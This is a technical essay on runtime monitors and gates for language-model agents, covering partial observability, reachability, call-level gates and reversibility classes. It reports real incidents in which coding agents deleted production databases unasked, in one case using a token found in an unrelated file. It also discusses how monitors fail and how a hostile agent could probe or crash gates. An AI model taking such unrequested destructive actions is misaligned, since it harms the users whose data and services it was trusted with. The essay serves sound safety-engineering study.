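Exact prediction requires the complete present state, and the second premise is that the monitor can't observe all of it. A car's monitor can't either, but a slightly larger margin makes up for small sensor errors. Whether something similar works for a language model agent depends on which facts the monitor lacks and whether it can look them up.

### The transcript and the true state

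A monitor for a language model agent reads the transcript, which records the prompts, the agent's tool calls and their results. The true state is everything that determines what the next tool call will do, and much of it may never appear in the transcript.

To delete something on a hosting service, an agent sends a token, a string of characters that proves it has permission. The agent usually can't tell from the token how much it permits, because the service keeps that information on its own computers. The transcript may also not show whether a backup exists, or whether a colleague has changed a file since the agent read it.

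Names can also be ambiguous. Software companies commonly keep a production environment, which customers use, and a staging environment, where developers try out changes. One customer of the hosting company Railway, serendipity-sws, had created staging by duplicating production, so both contained a database called Postgres, one live and one unused. In *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, the customer asked whether deleting the unused database would also delete the live one. An employee replied that the delete option in the database's own settings affects only the environment on the screen, but that another menu deletes the database from every environment. "Delete Postgres" could therefore mean removing an unused copy or the company's live data.

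A transcript can also be out of date or wrong. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep records between tasks, points out that a stored credential may keep working long after the user meant it to lapse. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another Railway customer reported that requests to delete a volume (a virtual disk that holds a service's data) returned success but the volume remained. A monitor that relied on those replies would have wrongly treated the volume as deleted.

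The agent's intentions are hidden as well, but the switching condition never required them.

### Checking every state that fits the observations

Control engineers deal with imperfect sensors by checking every state that the readings allow. Let o be everything the monitor has observed, and let B(o) be the set of all states consistent with it. The condition for allowing a command then becomes:

> Allow u only if F(s, u) ⊆ K for every s in B(o).

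If B(o) contains the true state, the command is safe in that state, even though the monitor doesn't know which state it is. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) applies this rule to continuous control by enforcing the safety constraint for all states consistent with the measurement uncertainty. The set comes from an observer, an algorithm that estimates the state from sensor readings. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) uses observers with guaranteed error limits, so the true state lies within a known region around the estimate.

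In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that is moving at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. If something blocks the robot's view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it must not proceed. The aisle may well be empty, but the readings also fit a state in which the robot would hit something.

Checking only the best estimate of a robot's state is unsafe for two reasons, according to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026). When the estimate reaches the edge of the recoverable set, the robot may already be outside it. The estimation error also changes as the robot moves, so a margin large enough now may be too small a few seconds later. The paper's method enlarges the unsafe set by the current uncertainty and treats surprising measurements as a worst-case disturbance. In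 simulation, it nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the safety check relied on the estimate alone.

The backup must work under the same uncertainty. Suppose a car's sensors detect an obstacle but not which of two lanes it is in. Steering into the other lane would avoid the obstacle, but the backup can't rely on this because the sensors don't show which lane is clear. Braking works in either case. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) proves safety for a backup that has only an estimate of the state. It constructs an envelope around the predicted path and shows that if the whole envelope is safe, the real path is too. The proof assumes that sensor noise stays below a known limit and that the measurements contain enough information to reconstruct the state.

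A safety margin can cover bounded sensor error because the possible states stay close together. In the braking example, a speed reading that might be 0.5 m/s too low moved the switching point by only about two metres. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) describes a case with no such bound, in which an attacker controls enough of the sensors that the remaining readings may be consistent with every state on an infinite line. Unless that line runs parallel to every boundary of the safe set, some of those states are unsafe, and no margin is large enough.

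The method also works when states are discrete. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) keeps a list of the states the system could be in and updates it after each action and observation. This requires no probabilities, but it requires a model of which states can follow which and what the system would observe in each. An agent's monitor could use the same procedure wherever somebody can supply such a model.

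### A staging database that may be production

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a staging database that the team no longer needs. The agent has a file labelled "staging" that contains a token and a database identifier, which is a meaningless string of letters and digits. In one possible state, the identifier belongs to the staging database, and in the other it belongs to the production database, because a colleague pasted it in while investigating a fault last month and forgot to change it back.

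The transcript is identical in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict in both. A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem, because the information that distinguishes the two states isn't in the transcript.

A worst-case check considers both states. In the second, the deletion destroys the customers' records, so the monitor blocks it, along with every other deletion that has the same ambiguity, including the harmless ones. There are only two possible states here, compared with infinitely many possible speeds for the car, but the two states differ much more. Two extra metres are enough to cover the error in the car's speed, but no slightly more cautious deletion is safe for both databases.

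A probabilistic check would allow the deletion if the chance of deleting the production database by mistake were low enough. Suppose losing that database would cost £500,000 and keeping the unused one would cost £50. The deletion is worth the risk only if the chance of a mix-up is below 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is £5,000 if the chance is 1 per cent, a hundred times the saving, but only 50p if it is one in a million. The decision therefore depends on the chance of a mix-up, which nobody has measured.

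This rate would be difficult to measure. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such deletions without a single mix-up, all from companies that handle credentials in much the same way. Accident reports don't provide the rate either. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but calculating a rate also requires the number of times agents did similar things without causing damage.

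Engineers have better grounds for their probabilities because they can test a sensor repeatedly and measure how its errors vary. Even so, Paudel and Borquez derive a guarantee that covers each moment separately, so the risk over a long run could be higher.

As a third option, the monitor can find out which database the identifier belongs to. Railway's documentation lists a command that displays volumes alongside the one that deletes them. The output that one customer posted in *Phantom volume visible in CLI but not in dashboard* shows the project and environment above the list of volumes. This query changes nothing and takes a few seconds. If it shows that the identifier belongs to staging, the monitor can remove production from the set of possible states and repeat the worst-case check. Deleting an unused database can usually wait for this query, whereas a car keeps getting closer to the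 obstacle while its monitor takes another reading.

The answer has to describe the database that the deletion will affect. It may describe a different one if the query uses a different token, or looks up a name when the deletion uses an identifier. The label can also be misleading, since some companies have customers on an environment called "staging". Somebody may also change the settings between the query and the deletion. A service can prevent this last problem by accepting conditional requests, such as "delete this database only if it is still in staging". Althoubi's safest file edits relied on the same kind of check.

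### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway, which hosted the database, published its own account, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Each company had a reason to stress the other's mistakes, so the points they agree on are the most reliable.

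According to both accounts, the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume with a single request. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The token gave access to everything the Railway account could reach, and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation.

Crane is the only source for the other details. He writes that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it had a problem with its credentials during a routine task in staging. He says that it found the token in an unrelated file and that the company had created the token only to manage web domains.

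Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token's permissions. Crane claimed that "every token is effectively root", meaning that Railway offered no way to restrict one. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the option wasn't obvious when creating one. Crane also believed that the backups had disappeared with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also kept copies at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway later recovered the data.

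When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, the incident is a real case of the staging example, but the reply is weak evidence. The model gave it after the event, in answer to an angry question, and a language model's account of its own behaviour may not match the actual cause. The two companies' accounts establish what the agent deleted, but they do not establish why it did so.

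PocketOS could not see several facts that determined the harm. Crane writes that PocketOS didn't know what the token permitted. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still didn't know whether the data could be recovered, although a copy existed. The effect of a deletion also depended on how the request was made, because Railway held volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours but not those deleted through its programming interface. Another customer had run into this difference on 13 April, when they deleted the wrong one of two volumes attached at the same location (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee pointed out that the documentation for the programming interface described the deletion as permanent.

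A strict worst-case check would have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless something in the transcript ruled out an effect on production. Listing the volumes by environment would probably also have revealed the mistake. The problem seems to persist in newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a database after mistaking a production environment for a test one.

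### Facts that no query returns

The second premise is true, but some facts are hidden only because nobody has looked them up. A query can restore the worst-case check if some system has the missing fact and returns an answer that is correct and will still be correct when the action runs. These conditions hold for many questions about permissions, environments and file versions, but for far fewer about what other people do with the data.

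Suppose the staging database really is in staging, and the development team has finished with it. Once a year, an accountant in another department copies some figures from it for the audit. No computer holds a record that she relies on it. The agent could ask everyone in the company, but she might be on holiday, or might know the data only as a spreadsheet link. If nobody objects, the deletion is more likely to be harmless, but somebody may still need the data.

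Undisclosed automation causes the same difficulty. A supplier's computer may fetch a file every three months without anyone at the company knowing. Thirty days of access records could easily miss it. A full year of records would probably include it, but not an emergency script that runs only when another system fails. Engineers sometimes switch a service off for a while and wait for complaints. This can reveal users missing from the records if they need the service during that time, but the shutdown itself could do harm.

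Sending a message raises a different problem because its effects depend partly on events that have not happened yet. An agent can look up who is on a mailing list today, but not who will join next year and read the archive, or which recipient will forward a confidential price list. These events belong to the disturbance w, so no amount of information about the present removes the uncertainty about them.

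In cases like these, the designers can't give the monitor a set B(o) that is certain to contain the true state, because nobody can list every person and program that might depend on the data. If they allow for any conceivable dependence, the monitor blocks nearly every deletion, but if they include only the ones they can think of, the guarantee holds only when their list is complete.

### Logs and the facts they leave out

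A strong objection is that software is easier to observe than the physical world, because a computer can record everything that happens on it. A database that starts from a known state and logs every change can reconstruct its present contents exactly. Databases routinely do this after a crash, but nobody can reconstruct the condition of a road this way.

The objection holds within a single system with a complete log. But logs record events, and harm often depends on facts that are not events or that arose in another system. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes such a case from February 2026. His agent was removing duplicate cloud resources with Terraform, which tracks the resources it manages in a saved file. The agent had replaced the current file with an older one that listed the production systems of his online course platform,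 so the clean-up command deleted those systems. Fortune (2026) traced the error to a small setup mistake on a new laptop.

Grigorev then looked for the previous night's backup. Amazon's event log showed that the system had created one at 2 a.m., but he couldn't open it and couldn't tell whether it was gone or just invisible to him. Amazon's support staff confirmed that the deletion had included all his backups, yet they found a copy on their side that didn't appear on his screen. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The log had correctly recorded the backup's creation, but it didn't show whether a usable copy still existed.

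A list of files can also remain after their contents are lost. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that an agent cleaning up a test copy followed folders that pointed to the live files and deleted about 48,000 of them. The version-control system could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the contents. The story relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it remains unverified.

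Grigorev could not have learned from better logs whether his backup worked, because nobody had tried to restore it. He has since set up a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. A monitor could now check whether a recent backup was usable before allowing a deletion.

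## Computing which harms an agent can reach

Even with a perfect model and a fully visible state, a monitor would have to work out every state the agent could bring about. The third premise is that nobody can usefully do this. Fifty years ago, computer scientists studied the closely related problem of whether a program on a shared computer could ever gain access to a forbidden file. No algorithm can answer that question for every system. No algorithm can work out every reachable state for every physical machine either, but engineers still manage to protect those machines.

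### Who can ever gain access

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table called the access matrix. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, because one program may have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object, such as "read" or "own".

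A fixed set of commands can change the table. A command first checks whether certain rights are present. If they are, it performs a few basic operations: adding or removing a right, or creating or destroying a subject or object. In the paper's example, a program called Sam creates a file called Data and becomes its owner. Owners may give other programs the right to read their files, so Sam lets a program called Joe read Data.

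The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacks it. Sam can always give away access to Sam's own files, which would make the answer trivially yes, so Harrison and colleagues leave out the subjects that the user trusts not to give access away. If an agent can email an administrator to ask for more access, the analysis may likewise leave the administrator out only if she would reliably refuse.

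Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every permission system. They built a permission system that simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, each symbol becomes a right that the subject has over itself, and each step of the computation becomes a command that adds and removes rights. One right appears only if the computation reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether this right will appear could also determine whether any computation finishes, and no algorithm can do that.

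An algorithm can always find the answer in the restricted case where every command performs only one basic operation. Few real systems are that simple, because creating a file and making somebody its owner already takes two operations. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the 1976 analysis of how hard the one-operation case is.

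The problem is also decidable if nobody can create new subjects or objects, but solving it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table. A real computer can hold only a finite number of objects, so in principle an algorithm could always decide its safety, though this might take longer than a human lifetime. Some designs are much easier to check. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

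Harrison and colleagues compare their result with one about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers of programming languages have a test that only unambiguous grammars pass. Some unambiguous grammars also fail the test, but this does little harm because most programming languages pass it. Harrison and colleagues wanted a similar test for permission systems but thought it would be very difficult to find one for a comparably useful class of systems.

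### Bounds for undecidable problems

Reachability is also undecidable in general for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes such as a gear shift. Engineers deal with this by over-approximating, which means computing a larger set that contains every reachable state, as the racing car's monitor did. So undecidability can't explain why the switching condition works for cars and fails for agents.

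One can over-approximate the access matrix too:

1. Add one row and one column to the table, to stand for everything that anyone might create later.
2. Ignore all commands' deletions.
3. Apply every command whose conditions hold, and repeat until no new right appears.

The final table contains every right that any present subject could ever acquire over any present object. Ignoring deletions can't make the procedure miss a dangerous right, because commands check only whether rights are present, so an extra right never prevents a command from running. The procedure must also stop, because with g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects, the enlarged table can hold at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) entries. For Sam, Joe, two files and four kinds of right, that is 4 × 3 × 5 = 60.

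Ignoring deletions without adding the extra row and column would not make the problem decidable. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* list it as undecidable even in the "monotonic" case, where commands never delete anything.

This bound can include permissions that no sequence of commands would grant. Suppose a web server creates public pages, which guests may read, and private logs, which they may not. The extra column stands for both, so the table wrongly shows that guests can read the logs. A designer can remove this false alarm by giving pages and logs separate columns, much as an engineer can replace one large box of possible positions with several smaller ones. A sound bound on an agent's permissions always exists, provided the table and the commands describe the real system, but it is useful only if it is small enough to leave the agent something to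 do.

### A file that contains a token

Suppose a coding agent works in a project folder. Its account can't delete the production database, but the agent can read every file in the folder and send requests to the hosting service. One file contains a deployment token, which the team uses to release new versions of its product. The hosting service also accepts this token for deletions.

The agent proposes to read this file, and a check of that one call finds nothing wrong. Reading changes no data, the database will still exist afterwards, and the agent's account will still have no right to delete it. But two rules describe what could follow:

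If an agent can read a file that contains a token, it can obtain the token. If it has a token that permits deleting a database, it can delete the database.

Applying the rules until they add nothing new gives the closure, which is everything the agent could become able to do:

| Stage | What the agent has gained |
|---|---|
| Start | Nothing beyond its own account's rights |
| After one step | The deployment token |
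| After two steps | The ability to delete the production database |

The computation is easy because each rule adds a single right, which puts the example in the class that an algorithm can always decide. A computer could search thousands of files and tokens in the same way. It is harder to find out which files contain tokens and what each token permits, and PocketOS didn't know this about its own token. If the monitor assumes the worst about every unknown, it has to block every read, because any file might contain a token for anything.

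Allowing the read and blocking the deletion when the agent proposes it works if the monitor sees every later call and recognises each use of the token. That is easy when the agent can only delete the database through a single "delete database" tool. With a shell, the agent could put the token in an ordinary web request, write it into a script that a colleague will run next week, or post it in a message where somebody else might find it. After the read, the monitor therefore has to recognise every possible use of the token instead of protecting one file.

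The monitor may also have little time to act. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the transcript would have had to react quickly.

The simplest remedy is to change the permissions. If the team replaces the token with one that can release new versions but can't delete anything, the second rule no longer applies and the closure stops after one step. The agent can then read the file without gaining the ability to delete the database, although the token still lets it release a faulty version of the product.

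### When the bound contains almost everything

The same closure grows very large for an agent that has a shell and an internet connection. A shell command can run any program, so a sound bound has to include whatever the operating system permits, as it did for the clean-up script. The agent could change or delete any file that its user can, and send any file it can read to any address. It could also use any access token in those files for any action the token permits. Some of those actions give access to other computers, which contain more tokens.

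Suppose the unsafe set includes every state in which a stranger has the company's customer records. If the agent can read a copy of the records and open a network connection, it can reach that set with one tool call. The strict switching condition would therefore never let this agent act, just as it would always block an agent with permission to delete a database. Because the condition doesn't depend on the task, it would block the agent even if the task were to correct a spelling mistake on the home page.

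This resembles the racing car whose predicted tube of positions grew until the backup drove nearly all the time. More precise measurements would have helped the car, because much of its tube came from uncertainty about where it was. They would not help here, because the agent could actually send the records to a stranger, and even an exact reachable set would contain that state.

The designers can shrink the set of harms the agent can reach by giving it less power. For example, they can have it work on a copy of the code, on a machine with no secrets and no network connection. The worst it can do there is ruin the copy, so the strict condition lets it run any command. But somebody still has to decide whether the new code may go into the live product, and the analysis of the isolated machine doesn't help with that decision.

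An agent's usefulness often depends on the permissions that make its reachable set large. An agent that answers customers' emails has to read their records and send messages. For agents like this, the third premise is largely correct, because anyone can compute a bound, but it blocks almost all the work. The premise is wrong for agents with a few narrow tools, and for broader agents during work they can do in isolation.

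### What a gate can enforce

A gate checks the call an agent has proposed, so it doesn't have to reject the agent for calls the agent could have made but didn't. Such a gate can enforce only some rules, and computer scientists had worked out many of its limits before language model agents existed.

In 2000, Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the violation. "Never change an account before checking the customer's identity" is a safety property, but "every customer eventually gets an answer" is not, because the answer could still come however long a customer has waited.

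Jay Ligatti and colleagues later described more powerful monitors, called edit automata, which can also suppress actions or insert new ones. Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the accounts. An edit automaton can hold back a payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both. Cordon's transactions similarly hold back an agent's effects until a check. A monitor that can only refuse actions can't make the entry appear. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that such a monitor can't force an action.

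The switching condition is a safety property because it forbids a definite event, which is leaving the recoverable set. A gate could enforce it if the gate could compute that set. In practice, designers choose rules that need much less computation, such as checking whether an identity check appears earlier in the transcript or whether the database lists a ticket as refundable. These rules refer only to the past and present, so the gate never has to compute a reachable set. They protect against a future harm only if the designers correctly worked out which present facts lead to it.

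### Gates that enforce one rule

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate on an agent that handles customer service for a simulated bank. The agent must confirm a customer's identity before it makes any change, so the gate intercepts every call that would change something. If no identity check has succeeded, the gate sends back a request to do the check first.

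With this gate, none of the agent's 467 changes came before the identity check. Without it, the agent made at least one unauthorised change in 4 of 93 tasks (4.3 per cent). A correctly programmed gate could only produce zero, so it is more informative that the agent remained just as useful. It completed 49.0 per cent of tasks with the gate and 46.2 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. The cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 US cents. Lim and colleagues ran this test once per task with a single model, and gave it exactly the documents it needed.

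The placement of the gate mattered. Lim and colleagues also built an agent whose software divided each conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification and execution, and sent the agent back if it reached execution without an identity check. Unlike the gate on the calls themselves, this check depended on the phase, and the software sometimes identified the wrong phase. As a result, this version still made unauthorised changes in 4.4 per cent of tasks. It also completed only 20.0 per cent of tasks.

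A gate can even help an agent complete more tasks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carry out any correctly formed request, including cancellations that the airline's rules forbid. Before each change, their four gates read the database and check that the change follows the rules on cancellations, baggage and passenger numbers, and that the agent has looked at the record. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Forbidden changes had been ruining tasks without an error message, whereas a gate's refusal gave the agent a chance to do something else.

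In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation. Agents without gates handled it correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts, while agents with gates succeeded in all 16. A gate that reads the booking from the database need not depend on the customer's claims.

The four gates differed in accuracy. In an audit of pooled runs, the cancellation gate correctly blocked 161 calls and made no wrong blocks. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but the agent should have made 40 of them. Both gates are deterministic, so they always give the same answer for the same call and database, even when that answer is wrong. The software also lets a call through if a gate crashes. This keeps the crash from spoiling a benchmark run, but it would be dangerous with an untrusted controller, which might find an input that crashes the gate.

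Designers also have to decide what to tell the agent after a refusal. The gates of Reddy and colleagues return a reason, which may account for some of the improvement because the agent can use it to replan. *KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) instead hides the gate's decisions, so the model can't tell a blocked tool from a broken one. This prevents a hostile agent from learning the rules by testing them, but also withholds useful information from an honest one.

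Zhang and colleagues found an even larger benefit in a simulated purchasing project. The agent had to carry out each step once, when the user asked for it, and decline any step that the user had cancelled or that depended on unfinished work. A large model handled 38 per cent of projects without a mistake when it relied on the transcript, and 98 per cent with a gate. A program that attempted every request would have scored 99 per cent behind the gate, because the task required only a refusal when a step was forbidden, and the gate supplied it.

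The benefit was smaller on the airline tasks, where an agent usually has to find a permitted alternative after a refusal. The same large model improved from 39 to 54 per cent. A smaller model, which rarely broke the rules even without the gate, gained nothing. In another benchmark, the gate had to interpret free text, and enforcing its decisions made the smaller model perform worse.

### The verifier tax

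*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem much less encouraging. It tested two fairly small models on 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In the version with the strictest checks, the model planned its next step and proposed a call. The same model, given different instructions, then acted as the verifier and checked the call against the company's rules. If the verifier rejected a call, the agent could revise it up to three times.

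For one model on the retail tasks, Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of forbidden calls. Yet the agents rarely completed a task without breaking a rule along the way. The figures are percentages of all runs:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
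| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Safe completion was just as rare without a verifier, so the table doesn't show that blocking unsafe calls ruins an agent's work. The agents failed most tasks in every version, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's successes involved a violation, whether or not its calls were checked.

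The 94.1 per cent interception rate is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. Sah and colleagues found invented or ungrounded data in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. If those violations were only the 6 per cent that got past the verifier, it would have had to reject roughly 10,000 other calls in that domain alone, but it issued only about 2,400 rejections in the whole experiment, not counting immediate repeats. The interception rate therefore can't include all the invented data. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a text-reading verifier has trouble establishing where an identifier came from.

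In one retail task without a verifier, the customer hesitated to give any personal details. The agent made up the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 and looked them up, and the benchmark's software accepted them. A gate that checked only whether the identity check had succeeded, as the bank's gate did, would have let this agent continue. Sah and colleagues propose a further gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. It would also have to accept details that the customer typed, but it could check for both sources by searching the transcript, without a language model's judgement.

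Most of the failures after a rejection would probably have happened anyway, although Sah and colleagues attribute much of the failure to agents' inability to recover from one. Agents did often get stuck, sometimes proposing the same call three times, but runs with a rejection and no tool error succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for runs with neither. Tool errors, such as badly formed calls, were associated with a larger drop. The success rate was 13.1 per cent in runs with errors alone and 7.7 per cent in runs with both.

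The clearest drawback of planning and verification in the study is the extra computation. Agents with both processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which Sah and colleagues call the "verifier tax". In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) instead use the term for the gap between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely. They attribute the gap to agents finding other unsafe routes, but that doesn't explain the similar results without a verifier. They do rate the certainty of this finding as "Very Low", though, because it comes from a single study that nobody has repeated.

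Checking calls one at a time has two weaknesses, and the τ-Bench results provide evidence about only the first. A gate can stop a forbidden call, but it can't make the agent find a permitted way to finish the task. The task may then go unfinished, though the refusal itself breaks no rule. The second weakness is that several permitted calls may together cause harm, as when an agent reads a token and then uses it. The violations that Sah and colleagues counted were individual calls that broke a written rule, so their study provides little evidence about harmful combinations. Dantas and colleagues found that existing runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, and they list enforcement over whole plans among the most important open problems.

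A gate with a memory can cover a combination of actions that its designers know about. For example, it could refuse all requests to outside addresses once the agent has opened a file containing a token. To write this rule, the designers must notice that reading the file leads to the deletion. They can find that path in a closure computed before the agent starts work, even if the closure is far too large to serve as the switching condition.

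## Actions that cannot be undone

The fourth premise is that some actions do irreversible harm in a single step. A rule that keeps an agent from taking such an action has to work every time, because a failure can't be repaired. The ban on outside requests after an agent has opened a file containing a token is one such rule. How many actions are like this depends on what "irreversible" means, and people often use the word for things that can be undone.

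### Who can restore what, at what cost and by when

When PocketOS lost its database, the deletion was irreversible for the founder but not for the hosting company, which could restore the data. A definition of irreversibility therefore has to specify who would do the restoring and what they would restore, since a recovered database doesn't include the bookings that customers would have made during the outage. Cost and time also matter. Cancelling a flight may return the fare minus a large fee, and a service may permanently remove deleted files after 30 days.

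An action is reversible for a given person if that person can restore a specified part of the earlier state, with specified resources, before a specified deadline.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) measures an action's reversibility in a given state as the chance that the agent will be back in that state within K steps. The estimate is a running average of past attempts, scored 1 if the agent returned before the deadline and 0 if it didn't. In a simulated grid with a cliff, a learner that used this measure and could also take back bad moves had over 99.8 per cent fewer falls. Most of the benefit came from taking moves back, which is always possible in a simulator but may not be on a live server.

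The measure has two other drawbacks for an agent's monitor. It counts how often the agent did return, which may be much less than how often it could have. The program also has to try an action to learn about it, so it would have to delete a production database to learn that the database can't be recovered.

### No warning before a one-step harm

A car that is 200 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s passes 78 tests before it reaches the switching point at 43.2 metres. The gap shrinks by 2 metres between tests, so the monitor can track the car's approach. An agent with permission to delete a database is one call away from the harm the whole time it works, so the monitor has no similar approach to track. The safety value V gives no earlier warning, because it measures what the best possible controller could achieve. That controller would never delete the database, so V stays high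 until the deletion and then drops below zero.

Since the strict switching condition would block this agent in every state, the monitor has to test each proposed call and allow it only if every state the call could produce is recoverable. The delivery robot's monitor applied the same kind of test to each proposed command, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a general design in which a proposed action runs if it is viable and a fallback takes over if it isn't. Cars and agents differ in what happens after the monitor makes a mistake.

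Suppose the car's designers move the switching point out to 60 metres. If the monitor fails to switch there and the untrusted controller accelerates as hard as it can, the monitor tests again a tenth of a second later. After five failures in a row, the car can still stop with about 3 metres to spare, but a sixth makes a crash unavoidable. If each test failed 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in a trillion. Real failures often share a cause, such as a broken sensor, so the true benefit is smaller, but extra distance still gives the monitor extra chances to switch. Designers can't add chances this way for the database. If the monitor misses 1 per cent of harmful deletions, those deletions go ahead, and the next test takes place after the data has gone.

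The formal guarantee in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* has the same weakness, because it covers the fallback only if the set of permitted actions has contained no unsafe action at any earlier step. After one such error, a car's brakes will probably still work, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Designers can at least concentrate their checks on the calls that cannot be undone. *MemTX* (2026), a memory system for agents, divides tools into reversible and irreversible ones and gates only the irreversible ones. For example, the gate blocks a refund while the agent's belief that the customer is eligible is still marked as tentative. The protection depends on somebody having sorted the tools correctly.

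### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026, propose a standard way to do this sorting. They assign each tool call to one of five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
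| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act without authorisation |

Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have permission to write that state back without anyone else's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The PocketOS deletion fails the second requirement because recovery needed the hosting company's staff, so for PocketOS it belongs in R3 at best.

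A call's worst effect determines its class, and a call that the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The operators can move a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first, but the software must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. Waghmare and Sufi don't allow this for disclosures, because restoring the earlier state doesn't undo what a recipient has learned.

The scheme was applied to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software. Of these tools, 333 change nothing, and 115 of the other 203 (57 per cent) are in R4. These are draft judgements made with the help of AI, and they don't measure how often real calls cause permanent harm.

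A review of 150 tools gives some idea of how reliable the labels are. Sufi was the only reviewer, and for most tools he approved ratings that an AI had suggested. He left two tools unrated, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the registry. The match varied greatly between classes:

| Class in the registry | Tools rated | Same class in the review |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
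| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The labels are fairly consistent for tools that do nothing and for tools whose effects are permanent, but very inconsistent for tools whose effects somebody might be able to reverse. The review gave 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools a more severe class. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. If the results were weighted by the registry's actual proportions, the match would rise to about 74 per cent, but that is still weak evidence of accuracy because no independent person rated the tools.

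The same call can have different consequences in different circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a formatted editor came back in none of them, while a page that saved every keystroke recovered everything in all three. A monitor would need information about which browser was running and how the page stored drafts to classify "close tab" correctly, and the transcript may contain neither.

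### What the gate would have caught
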